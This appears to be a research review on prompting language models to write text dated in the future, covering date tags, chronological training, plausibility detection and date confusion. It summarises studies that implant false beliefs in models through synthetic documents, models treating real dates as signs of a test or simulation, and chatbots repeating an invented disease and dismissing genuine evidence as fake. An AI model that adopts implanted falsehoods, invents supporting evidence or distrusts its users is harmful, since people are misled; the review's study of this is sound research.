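The best test of date tags comes from an older paper, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, and trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text, and another on the same texts without it. They then tested both on news from 2019 and 2020, years whose tags had not appeared in this further training.

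| Test on 2019–20 | Without date tags | With date tags |
|---|---|---|
| Names and dates missing from news (F1, higher is better) | 27.8 | 29.5 |
| Facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club (F1) | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| Perplexity on news (lower is better) | 14.37 | 13.58 |

F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The dated version did better throughout, but neither version could predict the facts that had changed since 2018. The dated version's gain on changeable facts came from better predictions of those that had stayed the same.

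The dated version did learn how uncertain to be about the future. As the researchers moved the year in the question from 2019 to 2029, its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. They also wrote 86 questions about future locations, such as which city will host a basketball all-star game or which city the Space Needle will be in. For facts that rarely or never change, the dated version's uncertainty sensibly stayed flat until 2022, about four years past the end of its training data, but then started to rise. The training texts were also all news, so the model never had to distinguish factual writing from fiction.

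### Training in time order

Developers normally shuffle documents from all years together, so a model may train on a 2020 article before one from 2012. Under the third method, they sort the documents by date and train on the oldest first, so throughout training the model predicts text written later than anything it has already seen.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a difficulty with the intervals between documents. If the documents arrive in a steady stream, each is only slightly later than the last, but if the developer leaves large gaps, the model gets few examples of predicting across a gap. They thought a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead could probably be run repeatedly to reach much further, but was less likely to jump a long way in one step. Errors would presumably build up over nineteen years of repeated predictions.

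Training in time order produces usable models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on text up to December 1999 and then added later text step by step. Nearly all the resulting models outperformed the older models BERT and GPT-2 on tests of language understanding. But in *TiC-LM* (2025), which uses 114 successive snapshots of Common Crawl, models trained only on new data forgot much of the older text. Preventing this required replay, which mixes old documents back into training, so some training steps no longer predict later text.

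Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly prediction gets worse with distance in time. They trained a separate model on each year of three web corpora, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and compared each model's error on another year's text with that of the model trained on that other year. The extra error grew smoothly with the gap between the years and was larger for predicting forward than backward. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports the same asymmetry with much older data. A model with a 1913 cutoff needs 30 percent more bits per byte for text written after its cutoff than for earlier text. So a 2045 prompt requires prediction in the harder direction, over a longer gap than Thomas and colleagues could measure.

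More encouragingly, they also found that the mix of topics, the grammar and the average meaning of web text moved away from their 2013 values almost steadily, which gives a model a trend to extend. But part of the trend comes from changes in how the data was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl began including many more sites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. A model that learns how text changes over time therefore also learns changes in the data-collection process, which Hubinger and colleagues call the camera.

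Sorting training documents by date can reduce the benefit of dating them. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated yearly records for 25,000 invented people from 2000 to 2024, each beginning with a phrase like "In 2010" and giving details such as the person's employer. They trained one model on each person's records in time order and another on the same records shuffled. The model trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year. The model trained in time order could mainly answer questions about the period it had just been trained on, having forgotten the earlier ones.

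Zhao and Zhu's explanation is that people rarely change jobs from one year to the next. In time order, neighboring training records mostly agree, so a model can predict a person's employer without using the year. Shuffling puts a person's old and new employers near each other, so the model needs the year to tell them apart. They found that the time-ordered model processes the year but makes little use of it. If this holds for web text, a model trained in time order would have experience with documents later than any it had seen before, but might largely ignore a tag saying 2045. Zhao and Zhu also designed an ordering that keeps stable historical knowledge while allowing quick updates to current facts, so this conflict may be avoidable. However, they tested their orderings mostly on synthetic records.

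Another design, *TiMoE* (2025), trains a separate model on each period and answers a dated question using all the models whose training data are no later than that date. A question dated 2045 would therefore use the same models as one dated today.

### Forecasting research papers

Some experiments come closer to the original request by asking a model to write the papers of the next few years. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) trained GPT-2 further on 37,816 abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019, used 2020 for tuning, and tested on 2021. The method tracks how each word's use changes from year to year, predicts the next change, and raises or lowers the word's probability accordingly. A gate sets the strength of this adjustment at each point in the abstract. Without the gate, the model strung fashionable terms together incoherently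 and predicted the 2021 abstracts slightly worse than GPT-2 with ordinary training did.

With the gate, perplexity on the 2021 abstracts was 19.81, compared with 22.76 for ordinary training on all the years and 21.06 for training on only the latest three. Researchers who didn't know which model had written an abstract gave the gated model 63 percent of the available points and the ordinary model 46 percent. They judged the research method to be new in 50 percent of the gated model's abstracts and 25 percent of the ordinary model's, but the research problem to be new in only 17 percent for each. "New" here means similar to recent work, and Li and Flanigan say that the model can't produce a completely new problem or method. One of its sample abstracts proposes finding names in text with word embeddings, which was not a new idea in 2021.

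Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave newer models the machine learning papers on a topic up to a cutoff and asked for five research ideas. A second model then checked whether papers from the next four months or so matched them. At least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched in 49 percent of cases when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76 percent when it first condensed the papers into a paragraph. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 95 percent with the same technique, but its ideas were also broader, which made them more likely to match a paper. The researchers couldn't determine how much of its lead came from this. They also caution that the models may have seen some of the target papers in training.

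*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports that training a language model on earlier papers made its research proposals more similar to the following year's conference papers. The paper acknowledges that this measure rewards mainstream and incremental work.

There is good evidence that information about time helps a model anticipate what researchers will work on over a few months to two years. The 2045 prompt requires much more. Forecasting that many groups will study a certain kind of antibody is a different task from forecasting which antibody will restore memory, and none of these studies tests the second.

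### Conditioning and counterfactuals

A 2022 exchange on LessWrong concerns what even the best prompt could achieve. An alignment researcher had argued that people would most like to read what their colleagues would write after decades in a stable environment, in a world where no AI was about to take over. The researcher claimed that prompting can't provide this, because a prompt conditions the text a model has learned to predict, while another world is a counterfactual.

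Expecting rain after seeing a low barometer reading is conditioning. Whether it would rain if somebody pushed the needle down by hand is a counterfactual question, and the answer is no. Jermyn's prompt about a ban on AI research in the year 2000 can be read either way. If the model conditions on the prompt, it predicts what usually follows such a description in text that people in our world write, which is probably more of a story. If it treats the prompt as a counterfactual, it predicts what researchers would have written if the ban had happened.

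A commenter objected that the training data include plenty of fiction set in other worlds, as well as historical and mistaken texts that don't describe the present world. The researcher replied that authors in our world wrote all of it. A LessWrong user can imagine what a person in a safer world would write in 2050, but doesn't know what that person would actually write, which is why one would ask a model.

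The commenter then distinguished two ways a model could read "A LessWrong post from a researcher in 2050". If it reads the line as fiction, it will follow fictional tropes and plots. If it reads it as a real post, it will extend current trends. The commenter said that nobody can set the reading directly, but enough prompting should get close. The researcher disagreed, but granted that the date alone might work, because forum posts cover a range of years and a model could learn how they change and extend that to 2050. But if AI is in fact on course to take over, every training document comes from a world where that is true, and the data contain no variation from which a model could learn how people write in a world where it isn't. The researcher allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but nobody could write that program without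 already knowing how to simulate them.

Because of this concession, the argument against counterfactuals doesn't rule out the Alzheimer's prompt, which contradicts nothing in our past and only calls for a later text from the same world. Jermyn's ban is different because a model's training data are full of evidence that it never happened. A later, more cautious version of his plan avoids altered pasts because a prompt designed to prevent the industrial revolution might still produce airplanes, since they are so common in the data. It calls instead for things like the next five years of forum posts.

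The researcher's argument seems too strong for cases in between. Countries differ in how much they spend on research and how strictly they regulate a technology, and these differences show up in the training data. A model could learn how they affect what scientists write and extend the pattern to a level of spending that no country has tried, just as it might extend a trend to 2050. This depends on the relevant feature varying in the data, but variation may not be enough. The years varied in Zhao and Zhu's time-ordered records too, and the model still made little use of them.

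Taking the prompt as real also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that treats the 2045 abstract as real still has to work out which treatment could restore memory, and if it can't, it will describe a plausible one that may well not work. A prompt can get at most the model's best forecast, which would still be more useful than a story if the model has learned facts that no single researcher has put together.

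### When the evidence points to a prompt

Adding evidence makes the text less likely to be a story, but it does little to rule out that somebody wrote it as a prompt. The editorial, the critical letter and the newspaper report are as likely to appear in a prompt written to extract a 2045 paper as they are alongside a real one. If a model treats such a prompt as a hundred times likelier than a real 2045 paper, ten more documents that fit both explanations equally well leave the odds at 100 to 1. An especially improbable detail could raise those odds, because people can put anything in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model that takes the text for a prompt might write what the person would have typed next, such as another editorial, and never get to the paper.

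The researchers consider two kinds of remedy. The first is to keep the model from recognizing that the text is a prompt. A developer could train a second model to tell prompts from real text and use only the prompts it accepts as real. The prompt writer could also leave out anything impossible to fake, though a model might notice what is missing. Date and source tags would help, but a model may know that people put false tags in prompts. The researchers doubt that any of this would work against a strong model, because detecting a fake is often easier than producing one.

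The second remedy accepts that the model will recognize the prompt, but aims for it to predict what would most likely follow if the text had appeared in its training data, rather than how a person would extend the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues thought this quite plausible but were unsure whether training would produce it. Prompt logs in the training data would still be a problem, so developers might have to remove them. The researchers expected AI companies to stop models from only extending their users' prompts for commercial reasons, since a model that does only that is nearly useless.

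Training a model as an assistant does much to make it take such a prompt seriously, because the model learns to answer a message instead of continuing it. But this training doesn't settle how the model reads the Alzheimer's abstract.

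## Whether models notice that a text is implausible

A model can read the Alzheimer's abstract as fiction, or weigh the evidence that it is real, only if it notices that the result or the date is odd. Otherwise, it will write the next paragraph of a medical paper.

A model has to detect that a claim is implausible, infer from this what type of document it is reading, and write accordingly. It can fail at any of these steps. It may detect that no treatment restores memory in advanced Alzheimer's disease but infer that it is reading a real paper with a mistake in it. It may also infer that the paper is a hoax but write an ordinary methods section anyway, because the user asked for one. Most experiments test only one of the steps, so a good result on detection does not show that the model will write anything different.

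### Detecting an implausible event

The cleanest tests of whether models notice implausibility use very short texts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with four endings each for *Shades of Zero*. Baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an air fryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible, and inside a sigh inconceivable, meaning that the event makes no sense in any possible world. For chilling a drink, the four endings are ice, snow, fire and yesterday.

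The researchers asked 149 people to sort the phrases into the four categories, and people's answers were highly consistent. In other questions, people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100, and they put the freezer and the sigh equally close to zero. Hu and colleagues also tested five language models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The probabilities the models gave to the phrases clearly distinguished all four categories, including these two.

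A sentence's probability depends on many things besides whether the event could happen, such as how common its words are. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore looked inside the models. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list layer by layer. The researchers gave a model two sentences that differ only in the ending, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven." and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." They recorded the activations at the final full stop of each and subtracted one list from the other. Then they averaged the differences over all such pairs, which should cancel out whatever concerns only cakes or ovens:

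v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

Here h is the list of activations, and v is a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from impossible to probable. To compare two new sentences, the researchers multiplied each one's activations by v, number by number, and added up the products. They classified the sentence with the higher total as more probable. They built a separate direction for each pair of categories and chose the layer for each direction by testing on held-back sentence pairs.

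The researchers then tried the directions on sentences from other studies, describing different kinds of impossibility. "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings" breaks a rule of biology, while "The laptop bought the teacher" gives a laptop a role that only a living thing can fill. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested, sometimes by a wide margin. Results for smaller models were mixed. Cruder distinctions appeared first, both as models got bigger and as training went on. Models first separated the inconceivable from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and finally the improbable from the impossible.

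The directions also track how people disagree. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that uses a sentence's position along three of the directions to predict what share of people would call the event possible. They fitted another that uses only the sentence's probability. These are some of their examples, with activations and probabilities from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
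|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions rank the sentences correctly by plausibility, including the doubtful case of staying awake for five days, though they rate staying awake for five years as too plausible. Sentence probability hardly distinguishes the sentences. The researchers picked these examples, but the directions also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did across three full datasets.

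There is some evidence that the directions affect what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two small models as the models wrote, a technique called steering. Given "Someone fixed the car with a", Gemma 2 2B normally suggests tools such as a hammer and a screwdriver. Its suggestions included a rubber band when it was steered toward the improbable, a broken mirror when steered toward the impossible, and a smile when steered toward the inconceivable. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It shows that adding the directions changes a model's writing, but leaves open how much the model relies on them without steering.

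The Alzheimer's abstract is much harder to recognize as implausible than a cake in a freezer. A treatment that restores memory would break no law of nature, and nobody can spot the problem from one word. A model has to know that current treatments only slow the disease and that the result would be major news. Somebody who knows this might call the result improbable today but possible by 2045. Models learn the boundary between improbable and impossible last, and even a person would struggle to say on which side this claim belongs.

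### Inferring the type of document

Detecting an implausible claim isn't enough for a model to determine whether it is reading a story, a hoax or an honest mistake. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about genre. They had the assistant version of Mistral-7B write texts on many subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo split these into chunks and label each one as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed wrong ones. The researchers then fed the chunks to Mistral-7B, averaged its activations over each chunk, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label.

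The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of each genre's chunks that the probe finds with how often it is right when it names that genre. On real web pages in eight categories, such as news reports, opinion pieces and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71. Probes did worse on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, so their success depends on something the model learned in training.

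This is decent evidence that a model registers broad differences between kinds of text. But code looks nothing like a story, and the drop from 0.98 to 0.71 suggests that the task gets harder as the genres get more alike. Hoax papers are written to resemble real ones, and the researchers didn't test whether a probe could tell the two apart, or whether it could pick out a novelist's mock abstract. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. People who look for internal signs that a model takes its situation for a staged test face the same difficulty.

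### What reaches the next word

A model's output probabilities can ignore an implausibility that its activations contain. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, gave dozens of base models pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and checked whether each model gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. One of their examples begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in one of these words:

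- "doctor" is possible and typical
- "guest" is possible, but unusual and unrelated to the topic
- "medication" is impossible but related to the topic
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

With 154 sentence pairs for each comparison, guessing would give about 50 percent. Gemma 2 9B did as follows:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Share of pairs where the possible ending got the higher probability |
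|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 94% |
| guest | stamp | 75% |
| guest | medication | 17% |

When the possible ending also fits the topic, the model appears to understand the event perfectly. When an impossible ending fits the topic better, the model prefers it about five times out of six. Gemma 2 9B scored lowest on this harder comparison, but the best model, BLOOM 1.7B, reached only 43 percent. Hu and colleagues found that probabilities separate the categories well, but their phrases weren't designed to compare possible endings with impossible ones that fit the topic better.

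Lepori and colleagues tested their directions on tricky pairs from the same source, using models that included Gemma 2 9B. The models consistently gave the wrong ending a higher probability, but the directions reliably identified the right one. So a model can contain the information that medication can't discover anything and still give the word "medication" a higher probability than "guest".

This isn't necessarily a mistake. People who write about cures mention medication far more often than guests, and a good predictor has to allow for writers who are careless or use figures of speech. But it is a problem for the claim that a model will turn the Alzheimer's abstract into a story. "Patients", "memory scores" and "follow-up" all make further medical vocabulary more likely. For the output to read as fiction, the implausibility of the result has to affect the model's predictions more than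 the topic does.

The earlier argument that stronger models would be more inclined to read the abstract as fiction also assumed that better predictors make better use of such clues. Michaelov and colleagues tested this with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On the easier comparisons, performance generally improved with training, and the largest models finished with the best scores. On the comparison between words like "guest" and "medication", no size got above chance, and the larger models if anything got worse during training. Lepori and colleagues, however, found that the internal distinctions get better with size. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and Michaelov and colleagues only tested sentences in which a lifeless thing does something that requires a living one. Whether topic still outweighs plausibility in much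 larger models is an open question.

### Answering questions about things that don't exist

Assistant models show a similar gap between what they can detect and what they do. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, make up concepts and write multiple-choice questions about them, treating each concept as real and marking one of four options as correct. Other models then answered the questions without being told where they came from. No answer is really correct, since the concepts don't exist, but the models chose the marked option 54 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

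In a second version, the model wrote a textbook paragraph about its invented concept, then based the question on that paragraph. Agreement rose to 86 percent, although the answering model saw only the question. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. They found some clues, such as a tendency for the marked option to be the longest, but none that explained the high scores.

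Some models refused to answer because the concept was fictional. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44 percent of the questions from the first version, but 87 percent of those based on a paragraph, which most other models hardly ever refused. Inventing a concept in more detail first seems to have made questions about it more convincing, so adding supporting documents to a prompt may also help make a paper dated 2045 look real.

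Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the models could detect that the concepts were invented. They added a fifth option, "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist." Separately, they showed the models the paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. The models often identified invented concepts when asked directly, but chose the fifth option much less often. The researchers concluded that models can detect that something is fictional but often fail to use this in a task like answering questions.

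The comparison isn't quite fair, because a whole paragraph gives a model more to go on than a question does. The models may also have detected that the concept was strange but answered anyway, since the standard prompt told them to be concise and reply only with a letter. They may have inferred that they were looking at a test question and picked the most sensible-looking option, as a student does when an exam uses an unfamiliar term. In that case they did act on the type of document, a test, where doubts about the concept don't matter.

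The wording of a question can also change whether a model calls a claim false. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, put 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, misconceptions and fiction, to nine models in several wordings. Only two of the models were reasonably consistent. Mistral-7B agreed with a claim that Canadian butter had changed its consistency in 2021 when asked "Is this true?", but disagreed when the user said they believed the claim and asked if they were right.

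Khatun and Brown also asked four models for short stories in which a given false statement is true. When the statement was fictional, such as that unicorns exist, the stories began in a world like ours, where nobody believes the claim until somebody finds a unicorn in the forest, rather than in one where unicorns are as ordinary as horses. These models are old, and current ones write better stories, but the result suggests that a model may carry its knowledge of the real world into the plot. If a model read the Alzheimer's abstract as fiction, it might well write about doctors who refused to believe the trial.

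### A hoax that chatbots took at face value

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. The team published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

In a May 2026 interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists the jokes in a fake paper about an invented disease. The lead author, whose name means roughly "the lying loser", works at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgments thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, and the funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The methods section says outright that the whole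 paper is made up, and so are its 50 participants.

According to Nature's report, as summarized in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the condition. When Osmanovic Thunström only described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

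She designed the experiment to show how text gets from the web into training data, but the timing suggests that at least some of the answers came by a different route. Copilot gave its answer within months of the first posts, which is very little time for a page to be crawled, used in training and reach the public in a finished model. Copilot can search the web, so it more likely found the posts that way and read them as part of its prompt. That would make the case a closer match for the Alzheimer's prompt.

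It is hard to say which step failed. A search tool may have passed on only an extract, without the Starship Enterprise, leaving little to detect. The model may have seen the jokes and still taken the text for a medical paper because the rest of it looked like one. Or it may have recognized a joke and answered the user's question anyway. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American quote individual answers but don't report how often chatbots got it right, so the case shows only that chatbots can make this mistake.

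People also took bixonimania for a real condition. A peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström thinks made it look more real to the chatbots. The journal article describes the eyelid condition soberly and leaves out jokes such as the mention of the Starship Enterprise, so even a model that is excellent at spotting jokes would find none there. Models also mistake real news for fiction, mostly when it is newer than their training data.

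### Training on invented documents

Researchers can study this more systematically by inventing the documents and training a model on them. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer has one language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that all treat a false claim as true, and then trains another model further on these texts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, with 40,000 invented documents per claim and as many ordinary web pages. They sorted the claims by how implausible they were:

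- events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable events from before the cutoff, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- glaring errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Researchers counted a model as believing a claim to the extent that it used the claim in other tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers might ask a model trained on this claim to write software for a smart oven and see which temperature it used. They also told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first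 principles.

For most claims, the models used the beliefs in tasks that never mentioned them, and defended them when a second model pointed out contradictions. Beliefs in glaring errors were more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law. As with the invented exam questions, the model worked with the falsehood unless someone asked it to look for one.

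Slocum and colleagues tried putting the claim in the prompt instead, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had written. Models used the claims in their work about as readily, but often gave them up under pressure. A good prompt set in 2045 may therefore be enough to get a model to work as if the trial had happened, even if the model drops the claim as soon as someone questions it.

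Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the claims as true, whether they came from training or from a prompt. A stricter probe, trained to catch implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, caught most of them but missed all the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found that a probe of this kind responded to features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text is. The model may therefore store some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. The finding may also just reflect a quirk of the invented documents, which contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

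In the variation most relevant to fiction, the invented documents carried a label saying they were false or synthetic. The model still learned to treat the claims as true, even though it judged the documents synthetic when asked to rate them. Telling the model to pretend the claim was true could prevent this, but only in a chat format.

This is probably because training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whatever the label at the top of the page. If thousands of documents give 450°F, the simplest adjustment is to expect 450°F more often everywhere. The model could instead learn to expect that number only in documents with the label, but nothing in those documents requires it to. So detection and inference can both succeed while the model is reading and still have little effect on what it learns.

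Models distinguish most famous fiction from fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had a model complete sentences such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". The score was the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. They ran the test with famous fictional things and with newly invented ones that the model can't have seen before, such as the Ondari River. When the test compared real things with newly invented ones, the original model scored 0.938, and training on invented documents about a single claim cut this to 0.620.

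Models probably treat Hogwarts as fictional because the web contains, besides the novels, a huge number of reviews, interviews and encyclopedia entries that describe it as an invention. When an invented disease first appears, no such texts exist about it. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, so newer models are more likely to know that it is a hoax, and nobody can repeat the original test with the same disease.

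In their main experiment, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim a user puts between special markers in the prompt, which is close to what the writer of a prompt dated 2045 wants. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim between the markers, and then tested it on new claims. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

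On simple questions, the original model went along with a claim in its prompt 9 percent of the time, and almost always named the prompt as its source. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. The researchers also used a tool that translates middle-layer activations into words. When the prompt contained a false claim, words like "false" and "mistaken" came up often for the original model and hardly at all for the trained one. The result for the original model agrees with the exam questions and the tricky sentence pairs, because its activations showed signs that the claim was false even when it might go along with it. It fits less well with Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe, which classified most prompted claims as true. The two teams used different tools on different models, so the disagreement may not mean much.

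Training of this kind could make a model accept the Alzheimer's result, but it has two drawbacks. In every test, the model was weakest on claims about events after its cutoff, because it knew nothing about them and tended to believe the prompt. The 2045 trial is such a claim. The trained model also invented supporting details for claims it accepted and dismissed the truth as outdated, so a model that believed in the trial would probably describe the treatment with great confidence and make up the evidence for it.

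## What models do with dates later than their training data

The Alzheimer's abstract is also odd because it is dated 2045, which is still in the future. To notice this, a model only has to compare 2045 with the current year, but its idea of the current year is unreliable because training ends months or years before most people use the model. A date after the training cutoff is often just today's date, so a model that took all such dates for fiction would mistake real news for fiction.

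The four readings of a strange prompt lead to different behavior when the text is dated in the future. A model that reads the text as fiction or a hoax should call it invented or continue it as a story. If it reads the text as ordinary with one odd detail, it should ignore the date or correct it. A model that accepts the text as really from 2045 should write about 2040 in the past tense. If it suspects that the text was written to prompt or test it, it may say so in its reasoning.

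### Misdated newspaper excerpts

Hubinger and colleagues published early evidence in January 2023. They showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, varied the dates and asked whether each excerpt was authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text indicated when it was written. One would expect this if the model took text from the future to be made up.

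Their other observations fit that explanation less well. The model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, although 2100 is further past the cutoff. It also accepted a story about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections when it was dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a report of snow in New York dated July. So the model wasn't checking dates against the text very carefully, and it may have rejected the 2050 article for reasons that had little to do with the date being in the future.

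The answer "inauthentic" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the whole article is fake or that a genuine article has the wrong date, and the second is the better explanation for a real news story relabeled 2050. Hubinger and colleagues give no counts. They only "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 interpreted text about the future as fiction, and they called for more study.

They also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present when it wrote a text set in the future, even when they told it not to. If anything, this seems to count against the idea that the model was writing fiction, since a competent story set in 2050 would use "today" to mean 2050, as a real article from 2050 would. The slips suggest that the model was writing a present-day text and adding a future date.

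### Gemini and the wrong year

In April 2025, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 started a thread called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on the company's developer forum. In its reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, Gemini had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and blamed them on the user's system clock. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologized and replied that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away. Gemini had an outdated assumption about the current date, and it treated the correct dates as an odd detail in an ordinary text.

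Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the date was 17 November 2025. According to BusinessGhana, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024, and it accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

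Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, Gemini 3 confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologized for "gaslighting" him. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* also reports that the model accepted the date once it had real-time information.

This is close to a test of adding more evidence to the prompt, and the evidence was genuine. Karpathy supplied the sort of supporting documents that Hubinger and colleagues recommend, and the model treated them as more forgeries. It changed course when it could look things up itself, in sources the user hadn't written. Search wouldn't help someone who prompts a model with a paper from 2045, because it would find nothing from that year.

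Search didn't fully cure the problem. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published parts of its reasoning about ordinary questions, which it had answered with search results in hand. The results were true, but the reasoning kept explaining them away:

| What the user asked about | How the reasoning explained the search results | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War | "alternate reality or satire" | Fiction or hoax |
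| Which language models are at the frontier | Speculation about models that don't exist yet, such as GPT-5.2 | Fiction, or forecasting |
| The vice president hosting a podcast from the White House | "almost certainly simulated", probably to test the model | Prompt or test |
| The most surprising events of 2026 so far | A fictional setting, a request for predictions, or a wrong system clock | Several at once |

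One user got nearly every interpretation except the correct one from the same model. In the podcast case, the prompt stated that it was 12 February 2026, and the model's reasoning treated this as further evidence of a test. Stating the date in a prompt can therefore make a model more likely to treat the prompt as a test.

The final answers were still nearly always reasonable. After deciding that the news about the vice president was simulated, the model planned to answer as though the search results described current reality. Similarly, the models in the exam-question experiment doubted a concept but answered questions about it anyway. Anyone who looks only at an assistant's answers will therefore underestimate how often it reads a text as invented.

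These are individual users' accounts, and people share the strangest cases, so the reports don't show how often this happens. The user who posted the reasoning also worked with assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI but complained of this behaviour only in Gemini, which suggests that it depends on how a developer trains the model. A reader guessed that Google had trained Gemini to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and that this made it distrust surprising text. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) includes a similar case in a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took consistent mid-2026 dates as a sign that its surroundings were simulated.

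A more systematic study from around the time of Karpathy's exchange looked at questions about recent events. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, collected 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and looked for the dates at which its accuracy suddenly dropped. They also counted how often it declined to answer after the last drop:

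| Model | Questions declined after the last drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% |

Models that rarely declined to answer mostly got the answers wrong. They accepted that the event had happened and made up the details, as a model would if it believed the 2045 trial was real. The models that declined may also have believed the event was real and just not known the answer. Pęzik and colleagues didn't record whether any model called an event fictional, and their instruction gave the models an easy way to avoid answering.

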